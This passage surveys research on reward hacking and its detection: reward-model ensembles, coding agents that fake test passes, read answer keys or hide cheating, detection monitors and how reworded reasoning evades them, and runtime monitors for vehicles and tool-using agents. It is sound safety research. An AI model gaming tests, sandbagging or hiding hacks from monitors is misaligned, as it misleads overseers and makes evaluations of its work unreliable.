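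Reward models may agree about answers unlike those in their training data because they all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. Suppose the summaries in the data have 20 to 40 words, and longer ones are slightly better. Five models might learn that each extra word is worth between 0.09 and 0.11 points. They will then score an 80-word summary between 3.6 and 4.4 points above a 40-word one. None of them has learned that a summary can be too long, because the training data contains no summaries that are too long.

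Shared errors can also come from the human judgements used for training. If people reward flattery, as some ChatGPT users' ratings apparently did before the GPT-4o update, every reward model trained on their judgements will learn to reward it too. Calibration tests won't reveal the error, because they compare predicted preferences with recorded ones. If raters choose the flattering answer 70% of the time, a reward model that predicts 70% is perfectly calibrated.

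*RewardUQ* measures calibration in this way. The methods it compared had similarly small calibration errors, and none was consistently best on a score that combined accuracy with confidence. The comparison left out reinforcement learning so that the details of training would not obscure the quality of the estimates. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but a good result doesn't show that the estimates will remain reliable once a policy is trained to raise the reward model's score.

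### Judges from different companies

Models that differ more might share fewer errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote of 100 people counted as the right answer.

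The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The correction that Kaur applies to families of similar tests then gives the number of independent votes that nine judges are worth:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited supply of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong about 29 of them, which is an accuracy of 90.9%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Kohli also found that the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel on this task and better on two others. (Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so "wrong" sometimes means disagreeing with a narrow majority of people.)

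Those judges faced a fixed set of questions, whereas optimisation can push a policy towards errors the judges share. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school mathematics without showing it the right answers. The reward was the logarithm of an evaluator's estimated probability that the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

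Averaging the rewards from four different evaluators made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the model found templates that most of the evaluators rewarded. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse.

This fits the proof that only outside information can reveal a shared error. A small amount of it helped a lot in this experiment, but the task had answers that anyone could check. Finding a trustworthy outside source is harder for open-ended questions. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models that they had kept out of their ensembles to serve as outside standards. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two models tended to prefer opposite answers. An error in the standard also looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.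 Using two standards can correct for this, but only if their errors are independent.

Certifying that the shared error is small takes far more outside information than stopping the collapse did. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee of this kind and tested it on mathematics problems with 80 pairs of candidate answers. Every bound was valid, but each was as wide as the scoring scale allowed and therefore useless. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

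Ensembles are still useful. In the same study, five reward models together picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did. More elaborate designs may do better. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains a reward model with several specialised parts, then merges them into one network. A larger reward model generally scored policies trained on this network higher than policies trained on ordinary ensembles. But their scores still peaked and then fell, and the larger model had learned from the same preference data.

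### Does sycophancy training disturb a model's confidence?

The trained policy's own confidence levels might also give a warning. If rewarding flattery made a model more confident without making it more accurate, an engineer could detect the bad reward by checking calibration on ordinary questions. Sahoo (2026) tested this in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* with three versions of Qwen3-8B, an open language model. One was unchanged, one had extra training on correct answers to 3,000 trivia questions, and the third went through 750 steps of reinforcement learning. The third version earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. Confident wording earned up to 0.5 more.

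All three models then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and world history. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, computed over groups of answers with similar confidence. A group with 80% confidence and 70% accuracy, for example, has a gap of 0.1. Sahoo also fitted a mathematical correction to each model's probabilities on 200 of the questions and measured the error again on the other 800.

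| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error (95% interval) | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55.6% | 0.097 (0.075–0.126) | 0.060 |
| Trained on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 (0.081–0.130) | 0.037 |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 54.9% | 0.103 (0.082–0.135) | 0.042 |

Sycophancy training did not cause the collapse that the paper's title describes. It raised the calibration error by 0.006, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 38% of the time. Sahoo reports that the effect is not statistically significant, but suggests that the reward left some miscalibration that the correction could not remove, since 0.042 is higher than 0.037. But 0.042 is also lower than the unchanged model's 0.060, so this is weak evidence.

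The training may have been too mild. Before it began, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo thinks this resistance limited the effect. The test may instead have missed the effect, because its multiple-choice questions did not include a user's opinion. A model that gives in only when someone suggests an answer would score as well on them as before.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

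An ensemble contains only the reward models that training happens to produce. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a wider set. It treats the reward a designer wrote down as evidence about the reward she intended, and includes every candidate that could explain why she wrote it.

In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for dirt, grass and targets, and tests it on maps that contain nothing else. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't mention. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through the lava.

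The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward the better it works in the situations she has in mind. If w is a candidate for the true reward,

P(written reward | w) ∝ e^(βV)

where V is the average amount of w that a robot would collect in the training environment by following the written reward, and β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each candidate. A candidate that penalises lava and one that rewards it give the same V, because the training maps have no lava. The evidence therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

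Suppose each step loses the robot 1 point, and the robot considers it equally likely that each lava square adds −10, 0 or 10 points. The short route has six squares, two of them lava, so it scores −26, −6 or 14. A detour over ten squares of dirt scores −10 in every case. The short route has the better average, −6, so a robot that maximizes its average score drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot compare the worst cases instead, −26 and −10, and it takes the detour.

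Using the lowest score protects the robot here because the candidate rewards disagree wherever the training environment did not determine the answer. The method can also detect when two measures that matched in training stop matching. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training, but lava later registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The written reward relied on one sensor, though a reward based on the other would have worked equally well in training. The robot therefore headed for terrain that both sensors classified as the target.

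In these simulations the method greatly reduced the number of runs that touched lava. It worked less well when the written reward used the output of a classifier that could recognise only dirt, grass and targets. That output is not a weighted sum of the robot's raw observations, which made it harder to infer a reward that explained the behaviour and to estimate how uncertain that reward was. The method also makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this would include a giant pot of gold, and they expect that the robot will need to ask the designer questions.

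The method detects situations that the designer never considered. The car on the ramp is a different problem, because it blocks the ramp in the same simulation the designer wrote the reward for. If the formula is based on the assumption that she foresaw what her reward would lead to, the blocked ramp will count as evidence that she wanted it blocked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' mistakes is simple and doesn't allow for systematic ones.

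The true reward, or something close to it, must also be among the candidates. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) otherwise requires little more than a prior probability for each candidate and a practical way to update it. Suppose every candidate for the traffic task combines average speed and gentle acceleration, and none counts the time passengers spend waiting on the ramp. The calculation can then assign a very high probability to one balance between speed and acceleration. Since no candidate penalizes a stopped car, the calculation gives the car no reason to ask for guidance.

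## What coding agents show about where the evidence of hacking lies

A coding agent is a language model that carries out software tasks by writing files, running commands and using the output to decide what to do next. Its written specification is usually a set of automated tests, but a program that passes them may still not do what the user wanted. The record of a run contains every command and file change, and often the model's written reasoning, so it gives an engineer far more evidence than the accelerations of a simulated car.

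### Passing tests without doing the task

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, took 1,860 tasks from public benchmarks for agents that work in a command-line terminal. They told agents to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended, and confirmed that this was possible on 331 of the tasks. The resulting dataset has 3,632 hacks by three leading models. In 2,243 of them, the agent's program passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 1,071 the agent made up the expected output without computing it, in 529 it read the checker's code or the answer key, and in 428 it altered system programs or standard libraries. (A hack can fall into more than one group.)

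Agents also hack when nobody asks them to. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 103 unprompted cases. In one, an agent had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. It wrote a script that did no training and presented a link to the reference model as the finished product. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more.

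Cheating can be common enough to make measurements of a model's abilities unreliable. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR found that this OpenAI model exploited bugs in the testing software, retrieved hidden answers, and tried to conceal what it had done. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR considers none of the estimates reliable.

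### Unusual runs and recognisable hacks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two methods of searching for hacks by o3, an earlier OpenAI model. On tasks with open-ended scores, staff first inspected the runs with anomalously high scores. In the three groups of tasks where this turned up hacks, they then examined every run and found far more, because many attempts at hacking had failed and so had not produced a high score.

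This method did not work on METR's other set of tasks. Many of those were pass or fail, and no score could exceed 1, so a successful hack earned the same score as honest work. For these tasks, METR had another model examine the outputs and report suspected hacks. Both methods had a very high false-positive rate.

The first method flags unusual behaviour, as Polynomaly's detectors did when they compared policies with a trusted one. It can find a hack that nobody has thought of, provided the hack affects the measured quantity and most runs don't contain it. The second method uses a model that has learned, from training or from its prompt, what hacking looks like. It can recognise a hack even if every run contains it, but it may miss a new kind.

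### Judging one run or comparing ten

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) combined the two ideas by asking language models to find the hacks in a group of runs. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations and three software engineers checked them. The 268 hacked conversations cover 54 types of hack.

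The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each conversation alone and 63% when it compared them in groups. These scores are macro F-1, the average of one F-1 for hacked conversations and another for benign ones, not the share of hacks caught. With TRACE's mix of conversations, a coin toss would score about 50%, and a detector with no false alarms would score 45% if it caught only one hack in eight.

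The 45% may partly reflect how the researchers asked the question. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) later tested six cheaper models on several datasets, one run at a time and with a different prompt. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified 82.5% of the combined MALT and TRACE cases correctly. Even if it got every MALT case right, its accuracy on TRACE must have been at least 68%, whereas a macro F-1 of 45% on TRACE allows an accuracy of at most 57%.

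Comparing conversations still helped every model that Deshpande and colleagues tested. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when it judged conversations one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it judged them in groups of ten. Detectors often classified a hack as poor engineering, and a hard-coded answer is probably easier to distinguish from sloppy work when other programs in the group compute their answers. Detectors also tended to treat a hack as acceptable if the user had accepted the result, although the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

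The benefit depends on what else is in the group. Deshpande and colleagues varied the benign share from 25% to 90%, and all the models did better as it rose. (They measured how well the models named the type of hack, so this is only indirect evidence about detection.)

This is a problem for reinforcement learning, one of the places where engineers most need a detector. In a common form of it, the model makes several attempts at each task, and training favours those with the highest rewards. Once the model has learned a hack that works, most of the successful attempts may contain it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained a small coding model this way and found that a penalty based on their monitor cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. If 85% of passing solutions cheat, independently of each other, only about one in 700 groups of ten passing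 solutions has an honest majority. An engineer could add runs known to be honest to each group, but someone would have to check those runs first.

### What the written reasoning adds

Bercovich and colleagues tested whether the evidence of a hack lies in what the agent did or in what it wrote about it. They had GPT-5.4 score their hacks and 2,352 honest runs for suspiciousness. In one version of each hack, another model had rewritten the reasoning to remove mentions of hacking. A second version removed everything the agent had written except its commands and tool calls, and kept the results they returned.

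*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) used the same data to train an encoder, a small network that turns each run into 128 numbers. Training gives two runs similar numbers if they match on three facts: whether the run earned the reward, whether it contained a hack, and whether the agent had instructions to hack. A simple classifier uses the 128 numbers to estimate the probability of a hack. Training the network took 15 hours on a laptop, and by a rough estimate it costs about a ten-thousandth as much per run as the GPT-5.4 judge.

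| Detector | What it could use | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Everything, including the instruction to hack | 96.8% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | Actions and rewritten reasoning | 94.7% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | Actions and results only | 91.7% | 44% |
| Encoder | Actions and rewritten reasoning | 94.7% | 83% |
| Encoder trained with reasoning | Actions and results only | 62.1% | 9% |
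| Encoder trained without reasoning | Actions and results only | 76.3% | 23% |

AUROC understates how much worse the GPT-5.4 judge does in its last row than in its first. It falls by only five points, while the share of hacks the judge catches at a fixed false-positive rate falls by nearly half.

(The two detectors faced slightly different tests. On the same 442 runs, with rewritten reasoning, the encoder caught 91% of hacks and GPT-5.4 caught 71%.)

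The encoder trained on actions caught hacks in which the agent searched for files with names like "check" or "verify", or looked for secrets in a program. The hacks it missed consisted mostly of commands that list, open and search files, which honest agents also use routinely. But GPT-5.4 caught almost twice as many hacks from the same kind of record, so the actions must contain evidence that the encoder didn't use. Whether opening a file is innocent depends on what the file is for, and a small network trained on a few thousand runs probably can't infer that.

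Relying on an agent's reasoning is risky because the agent doesn't have to write down what it is doing. Belenky and colleagues had a model reword the reasoning in 30 hacks that the encoder had caught, leaving the commands unchanged. The encoder then missed seven of the 30.

Other studies found that reasoning mattered less. METR's best monitors reached an AUROC of 96% for reward hacking on MALT, and access to the agents' reasoning made little difference. It mattered much more for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, because a hack has to appear in the agent's code but a decision to do badly may not. *Terminal Wrench* may have found a larger effect partly because it removed the agent's ordinary commentary as well as its reasoning. In *RH-Detect*, removing the reasoning lowered the AUROC of one judge from 97.7% to 95.0% and raised that of a much smaller one from 77.9% to 84.9%,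 perhaps because the smaller model handled the extra text poorly.

Jiang and colleagues got the best figures without using written reasoning as evidence. Their monitor combines the coding model's activations as it writes with simple features of the finished files. Given two attempts at the same problem, only one of which used a shortcut, it gave the shortcut the higher score 99.7% of the time. This was partly an easy case because, where the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of the shortcuts involved editing them, and a formal rule against doing so would have caught those too. The model that labelled the data had also seen a comparison of the original and final tests, which favours a monitor that uses similar features.

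Their more general finding is that monitors detect attempted hacks better when failed attempts are also labelled as hacks in training. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test, but another test still fails. If the labels mark only successful hacks, this run goes into the training data as an example of acceptable behaviour. Where tests were editable, monitors trained on such labels recognised successful hacks well, but their AUROCs for attempts in general were only 13–65%. Those below 50% tended to rate attempted hacks as less suspicious than honest work. Labelling every attempt as a hack raised the range to 96–100%. METR's search for high scores missed failed attempts for much the same reason.

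### How often an alarm is right

The encoder catches 83% of hacks at a 5% false positive rate, but the share of its alarms that are real depends on how common hacks are. Suppose 1% of runs contain a hack. Out of 10,000 runs, the encoder would flag 83 of the 100 with a hack and 495 of the 9,900 without one, so about 14% of its 578 alarms would be real.

| Share of runs with a hack | Real alarms, encoder with reasoning (83% caught) | Real alarms, GPT-5.4 on actions (44% caught) | Real alarms, encoder on actions (23% caught) |
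|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| 16% | 76% | 63% | 47% |
| 85% | 99% | 98% | 96% |

The third row uses METR's minimum for successful runs on long tasks, and even the weakest detector there is right nearly half the time. As hacking becomes more common, a recogniser's alarms become more trustworthy and comparison within a group becomes less useful. An engineer training a model that may be learning to hack therefore has good reason to use a recogniser. If hacks are rare and she has honest runs to compare with, it makes more sense to look for unusual runs, though most of those she finds will be harmless.

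At a prevalence of 1%, she would need a false-positive rate of about 0.8% for half the alarms to be real, assuming the encoder still caught 83% of hacks. In practice, the stricter threshold needed for that rate would catch fewer. METR similarly considers its own monitors useful for people who have time to review false alarms, but says they need much improvement for anyone who can accept only a few.

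### One command in 264

Reviewing an alarm takes time because the hack may be a tiny part of the run. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a benchmark of 169 runs in which agents do machine learning research, such as training a model to reach the highest possible accuracy. Each run contains at least one hack. The median run has 264 commands and over a million characters of text, and the median number of hacking commands is one.

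Averaging an anomaly score over the whole run would hide that one command, just as a mean distance can hide a few unusual days in the pandemic task. Taking the highest score avoids this, but an honest run of 264 commands will often contain an odd one.

The monitors in HackBench had to identify the exact commands involved in the hack. The best, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 of 65%. On average, it found 73% of the hacking commands in a run, and 70% of the commands it named were hacking commands. Six of the eight models scored below 53%. Because every run contains a hack, the benchmark can't measure how often these models would flag a run without one.

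Many of these hacks are hard to recognise without knowing the science. One agent forced its predictions to match the known balance of classes in the test set. Another, tasked with making a language model run faster, returned dummy output during the speed test, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second. A monitor can detect that such a command defeats the purpose of a measurement only if it has information about that purpose.

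### Loopholes planted on purpose

All these results rely on a person or a model labelling the runs correctly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) reduce this dependence by planting the loopholes themselves. In the word game Wordle, for example, they hide a file containing the answer, and the software records a hack whenever the agent opens it. They tested twelve models on games with four kinds of loophole, and average hack rates ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%.

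Models generally hacked more when the games were harder. A model that remembered earlier games almost always hacked again after hacking once, so ten games in one session are far from ten independent tests.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies the method to 89 realistic terminal tasks. It puts the reference solution and the tests in a folder called "admin" and records every access to those files. The table shows how often the models opened or changed them.

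| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

A general warning helped four of the models but not Gemini. In one run with this warning, Gemini considered whether using the reference solution would be an exploit and concluded that it was "valid problem-solving". When told not to read the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 reasoned that running the scripts inside might still be allowed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the non-profit research institute MIRI, reports that a model hacked in 80% of cases under the original prompt and in 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

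Because these labels are so reliable, standard statistics apply easily. When told not to read the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol opened none of the files in 88 runs, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.3% on how often it would open one in similar tasks. But the bound covers only this folder. An agent that cheats another way counts as honest, so Roth and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds on hacking.

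The labels show only that an agent opened a file, which doesn't quite establish that it cheated. A notice in the folder said the files were for checking the benchmark but did not tell agents to keep out. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. Some users would not object to that.

A model's hacking rate on one kind of loophole is also a poor predictor of its rate on another. Roth and colleagues ran four of the five models, all but Gemini, on two other benchmarks. The models hacked 78–100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and can only be passed by cheating, but at most 2% in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often when it could open the planted folder but least often on ImpossibleBench.

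### Elicited, invented and natural hacks

Researchers asked for most of the hacks in these datasets, which makes some of them too easy to detect. In the original *Terminal Wrench* runs, the agent's instructions to hack are visible, and Belenky and colleagues found that a classifier that only counted words in the first two steps reached an AUROC of about 97%. Even after a model rewrote the text to remove such clues, 34% of the hacks still referred to the instruction to hack. Belenky and colleagues removed these before training their encoder, but the remaining agents had also started out looking for a loophole. An agent that starts cheating after its honest attempts fail may leave different evidence.

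There is some evidence that elicited and unprompted hacks leave similar trails. In the elicited hacks, about 54% of the encoder's signal came from the first fifth of the run, when agents were inspecting the checker. In the planted-loophole tasks, where nobody asked the agents to hack, half of those that did had opened the files within the first quarter of the run. But the folder was easy to find, so the pattern may not hold for hacks that take more work.

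Invented hacks may be less crude than natural ones, since the instructions for generating TRACE asked for hacks that were subtle and hard to spot. Li and colleagues wanted natural hacks for HackBench but found that agents rarely hacked when told not to, and then only in a few ways. They collected 41 natural cases. For the other 128, a language model inserted hacking commands into honest runs and changed the later output to match.

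*RH-Detect* shows how much a detector's performance can depend on the source of the data. Its best model had an AUROC of 96.2% over six datasets, but the four strongest models that covered all six were 11–16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the rest. Both contain long runs with tools, but they also differ from the other datasets in other ways, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap. Quan and colleagues also trained a small model to detect hacks, testing it each time on a dataset left out of training. Its average AUROC rose from 85.9% to 89.5%, but on one dataset it fell from 86.9% to 72.9%.

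Datasets of natural hacks have their own bias, because they include only the hacks that researchers found. METR found its examples by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using models to classify runs. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to pick out candidates. A hack that leaves an ordinary score and no telling words is less likely to get into either dataset, so a detector's success rate on these datasets may overstate how well it detects natural hacks in general. METR estimates that 6% of the 8,229 MALT runs it presumed benign without review are mislabeled. That would be about 490 runs, though not necessarily all hacks, compared with 103 confirmed natural hacks.

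To learn what a detector misses, people have to read a random sample of the runs it didn't flag. In the example with 1% prevalence, the encoder misses 17 hacks among 9,422 unflagged runs. Even reviewers who never made a mistake would have to read about 1,520 of those runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the hacks.

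## What runtime monitors catch when the reward is wrong

The detectors for coding agents mostly rely on a trained model to identify hacking. A runtime monitor, by contrast, is a program that checks a running system's trajectory against a formal specification. It needs no examples of bad behaviour, but somebody has to write the specification, and the monitor helps against a wrong reward only if the specification covers something the reward leaves out.

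### Scoring a run against a rule

Many monitors for vehicles and robots use signal temporal logic (STL), a language for rules about quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a limit. Words such as "and", "not", "always" and "eventually" combine these statements into formulas, and the last two apply over a stated period.

Checking a run against a formula gives a verdict and a number called robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For a basic statement, robustness is the margin between the measured value and the limit. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the lower of two robustness values, "always" takes the lowest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical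 Guarantees*, describe robustness as the amount of noise that could be added to a run before its verdict changed.

Suppose the engineer adds a rule that no car on the ramp may wait more than 60 seconds. If w(t) is the longest wait so far at time t, the formula is

always (60 − w(t) ≥ 0)

and its robustness is 60 minus the longest wait in the run. A run in which every car merges within 5 seconds scores at least 55. If a car blocks the ramp for 300 seconds, the run scores −240, although average speed looks excellent. An engineer who plots both numbers during training will see the reward rise as robustness falls below zero.

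She can infer from this conflict that the reward, the rule or both are wrong, but not which. If the car is waiting for an ambulance to pass, for example, the rule is at fault. Blocked ramps used to belong to the specification gap because they didn't break the collision rule. Now that they break a written rule, she can use ordinary testing to put an upper bound on how often they happen.

If "waiting" means a speed of exactly zero, a car that creeps forward a centimetre a second never waits, and its run keeps a score of 60. The engineer could add a rule that every car must pass the merging point within 120 seconds of entering the ramp. She also has to let the simulation run long enough, since a run that ends after 50 seconds cannot break a 60-second rule.

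### Warnings before the rule breaks

By the time a wait reaches 60 seconds, the passengers are already late. Predictive monitoring tries to raise the alarm earlier, while the system can still switch to a safer mode. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, set out a method that works with any forecaster, including a neural network:

1. Train a forecaster on recorded runs, so that it can predict the rest of a run from its beginning.
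2. Take separate calibration runs, cut each one off at the same moment, and forecast the rest. Compute the robustness of the forecast run and subtract the robustness of the real one. The difference measures how optimistic the forecast was.
3. Use conformal prediction to choose a margin C that the difference for a new run will stay within at least 95% of the time.
4. In use, forecast the current run, compute its robustness and subtract C. Raise an alarm if the result is negative.

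Suppose C is 15 seconds. A car has waited 20 seconds, and the forecaster predicts that it will merge after a total of 35. The predicted robustness is 25 and the lower bound is 10, so the monitor raises no alarm. For another car, the forecaster predicts a total wait of 50 seconds, which gives a lower bound of −5 and triggers an alarm.

By the usual conformal argument, the real robustness is at least as high as the lower bound in 95% of runs. The monitor therefore misses a violation in at most 5% of all runs, but it may miss more than 5% of the violations. If only 2% of runs break the rule, a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet the same standard. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem in their driver warnings by calibrating only on dangerous situations, which limits the share of dangers that the system misses.

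Lindemann and colleagues tested their method on a simulated F-16 fighter, with a rule that it must stay at or above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They trained the forecaster on 1,520 flights and calibrated on 5,680. On 100 further flights, the forecast was too optimistic by more than C four times, close to the expected five. They also report that in all 100 flights, a positive lower bound implied that the plane obeyed the rule. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the implication counts as true on any flight where the bound is not positive, so a monitor that raised the alarm on every flight would also score 100 out of 100.

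For two self-driving controllers on a long simulated bend, with 200 calibration runs each, the error stayed within C in 92 to 98 of 100 test runs. If the true coverage were exactly 95%, 100 test runs would give 92 or fewer about one time in eight. The researchers checked one rule about staying near the middle of the lane and another about returning to it promptly. They didn't have to retrain the forecasters for the second rule, because the forecasters predict the car's motion rather than whether it will satisfy a rule.

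A more cautious version of the method bounds the forecast error at every future step and computes the worst case. It gives lower scores, but it shows which part of a rule is at risk of being violated.

### When the policy or the rule changes

A predictive monitor is least reliable when a policy has just begun exploiting its reward in a new way. Suppose the forecaster was trained on cars that merge. When a car stops for good, the forecaster may keep predicting that it will merge in a few seconds, and C will be far too small because it was also calibrated on cars that merge. The plain 60-second rule needs no forecast or calibration, so it still registers the violation, whatever the car did in earlier runs.

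In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) raise C to keep the forecast reliable under a shift up to a stated size. If the user measures the shift by total variation, she adds the allowed shift to the target coverage. In one example, the target was 80% and the allowed shift was 0.142, so C rose from about the 80th percentile of the forecast errors to the 94th. Over 50 repetitions, only the adjusted version reached the target.

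Once the allowed shift is as large as the allowed failure probability, C becomes infinite and every run sets off an alarm. Even a small physical change can be enough. In an experiment with a simulated robot arm, Zhao and colleagues moved the range of the box's starting positions by one centimetre along each of two directions, and estimated the resulting shift in forecast errors as 0.051. C stayed finite because they allowed a failure probability of 20%, but at 5% it would have been infinite. A change from merging to blocking is a far larger shift, of nearly 1.

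They could estimate the shift because they had runs from the new setting. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the method to swarms of drones, including one where a drone deliberately departs from its normal control strategy. They acknowledge that in practice nobody knows the exact size of the shift beforehand, and treat it as a parameter that the user chooses.

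The rule may change too, for example when a city adds a limit on waiting after residents complain. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does not need a new calibration each time. It uses images to estimate the robustness of 70 simple statements, such as "the front has been clear for the last four steps". One calibration gives lower bounds for all 70, and users can then join the statements with "and" and "or". These operations only take the lower or the higher of two scores, so valid bounds on the parts give a valid bound on the whole.

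On real driving data from Waymo, the bounds held at least 90% of the time for every rule, as promised. But a monitor can meet this guarantee and still miss a large share of violations when they are rare. For one safety rule, which the cars obeyed 96% of the time, the monitor certified 85% of moments as safe and was wrong on 1.5% of those. These errors made up 31.9% of all the moments when a car was breaking the rule. A stricter calibration, valid for every moment of a run at once, removed the errors but certified only 52% of moments.

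The list of simple statements also limits which rules a user can add later. If none of the 70 involves waiting time, no combination of them can express a limit on waiting.

### Rules for agents that use tools

A monitor can check the order in which a language-model agent calls tools. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call before it runs. A developer writes rules such as "before looking up an order, the agent must have identified the customer, and the order must belong to that customer". A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, tests whether the proposed call would break a rule. If it would, the language model has to generate another call. After too many failures, Agent-C issues a harmless error message instead.

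Kamath and colleagues proved that every run that ends normally under this system complies with the rules. They tested it on simulated customer service and compared it with AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based system, and DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge calls against a policy written in plain English. The table shows the results for 50 ordinary airline tasks, averaged over three trials. The last column is the first minus the second.

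| Agent | Followed the rules | Followed the rules and completed the task | Followed the rules but failed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no monitor | 70.0% | 42.0% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 43.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, no monitor | 35.3% | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 69.4% | 17.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 79.3% | 38.7% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 35.8% | 64.2% |

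If the benchmark's test of completion stands for the intended objective, the last column is the specification gap. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, enforcement eliminated violations in 30% of runs, but the share of completed tasks rose by only 1.5 points. Nearly all the other violations became failures that obeyed the rules. This is still an improvement, because an unfinished request usually does less harm than a stranger's data in the wrong hands. But "100% conformance" describes the written rules only. An agent that answered every request with Agent-C's error message would also score 100%. (The retail tasks went better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C completed 80.5% of them.)

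Agent-C helped most under attack. In 17 retail cases where a customer tried to get something forbidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in five without a monitor and in none with Agent-C. Seventeen cases without harm would normally support only a 95% upper bound of 16% on the harm rate, but the proof also rules out any call that breaks the rules as written, however many customers try.

Writing the rules correctly is harder than it looks. The retail policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues print a formula that they call a faithful translation of this rule. It checks that the payment method matches the original or that its name contains "gift_card". As printed, the formula would accept someone else's gift card. Another part of the system may well reject such a card, but the solver would report no violation.

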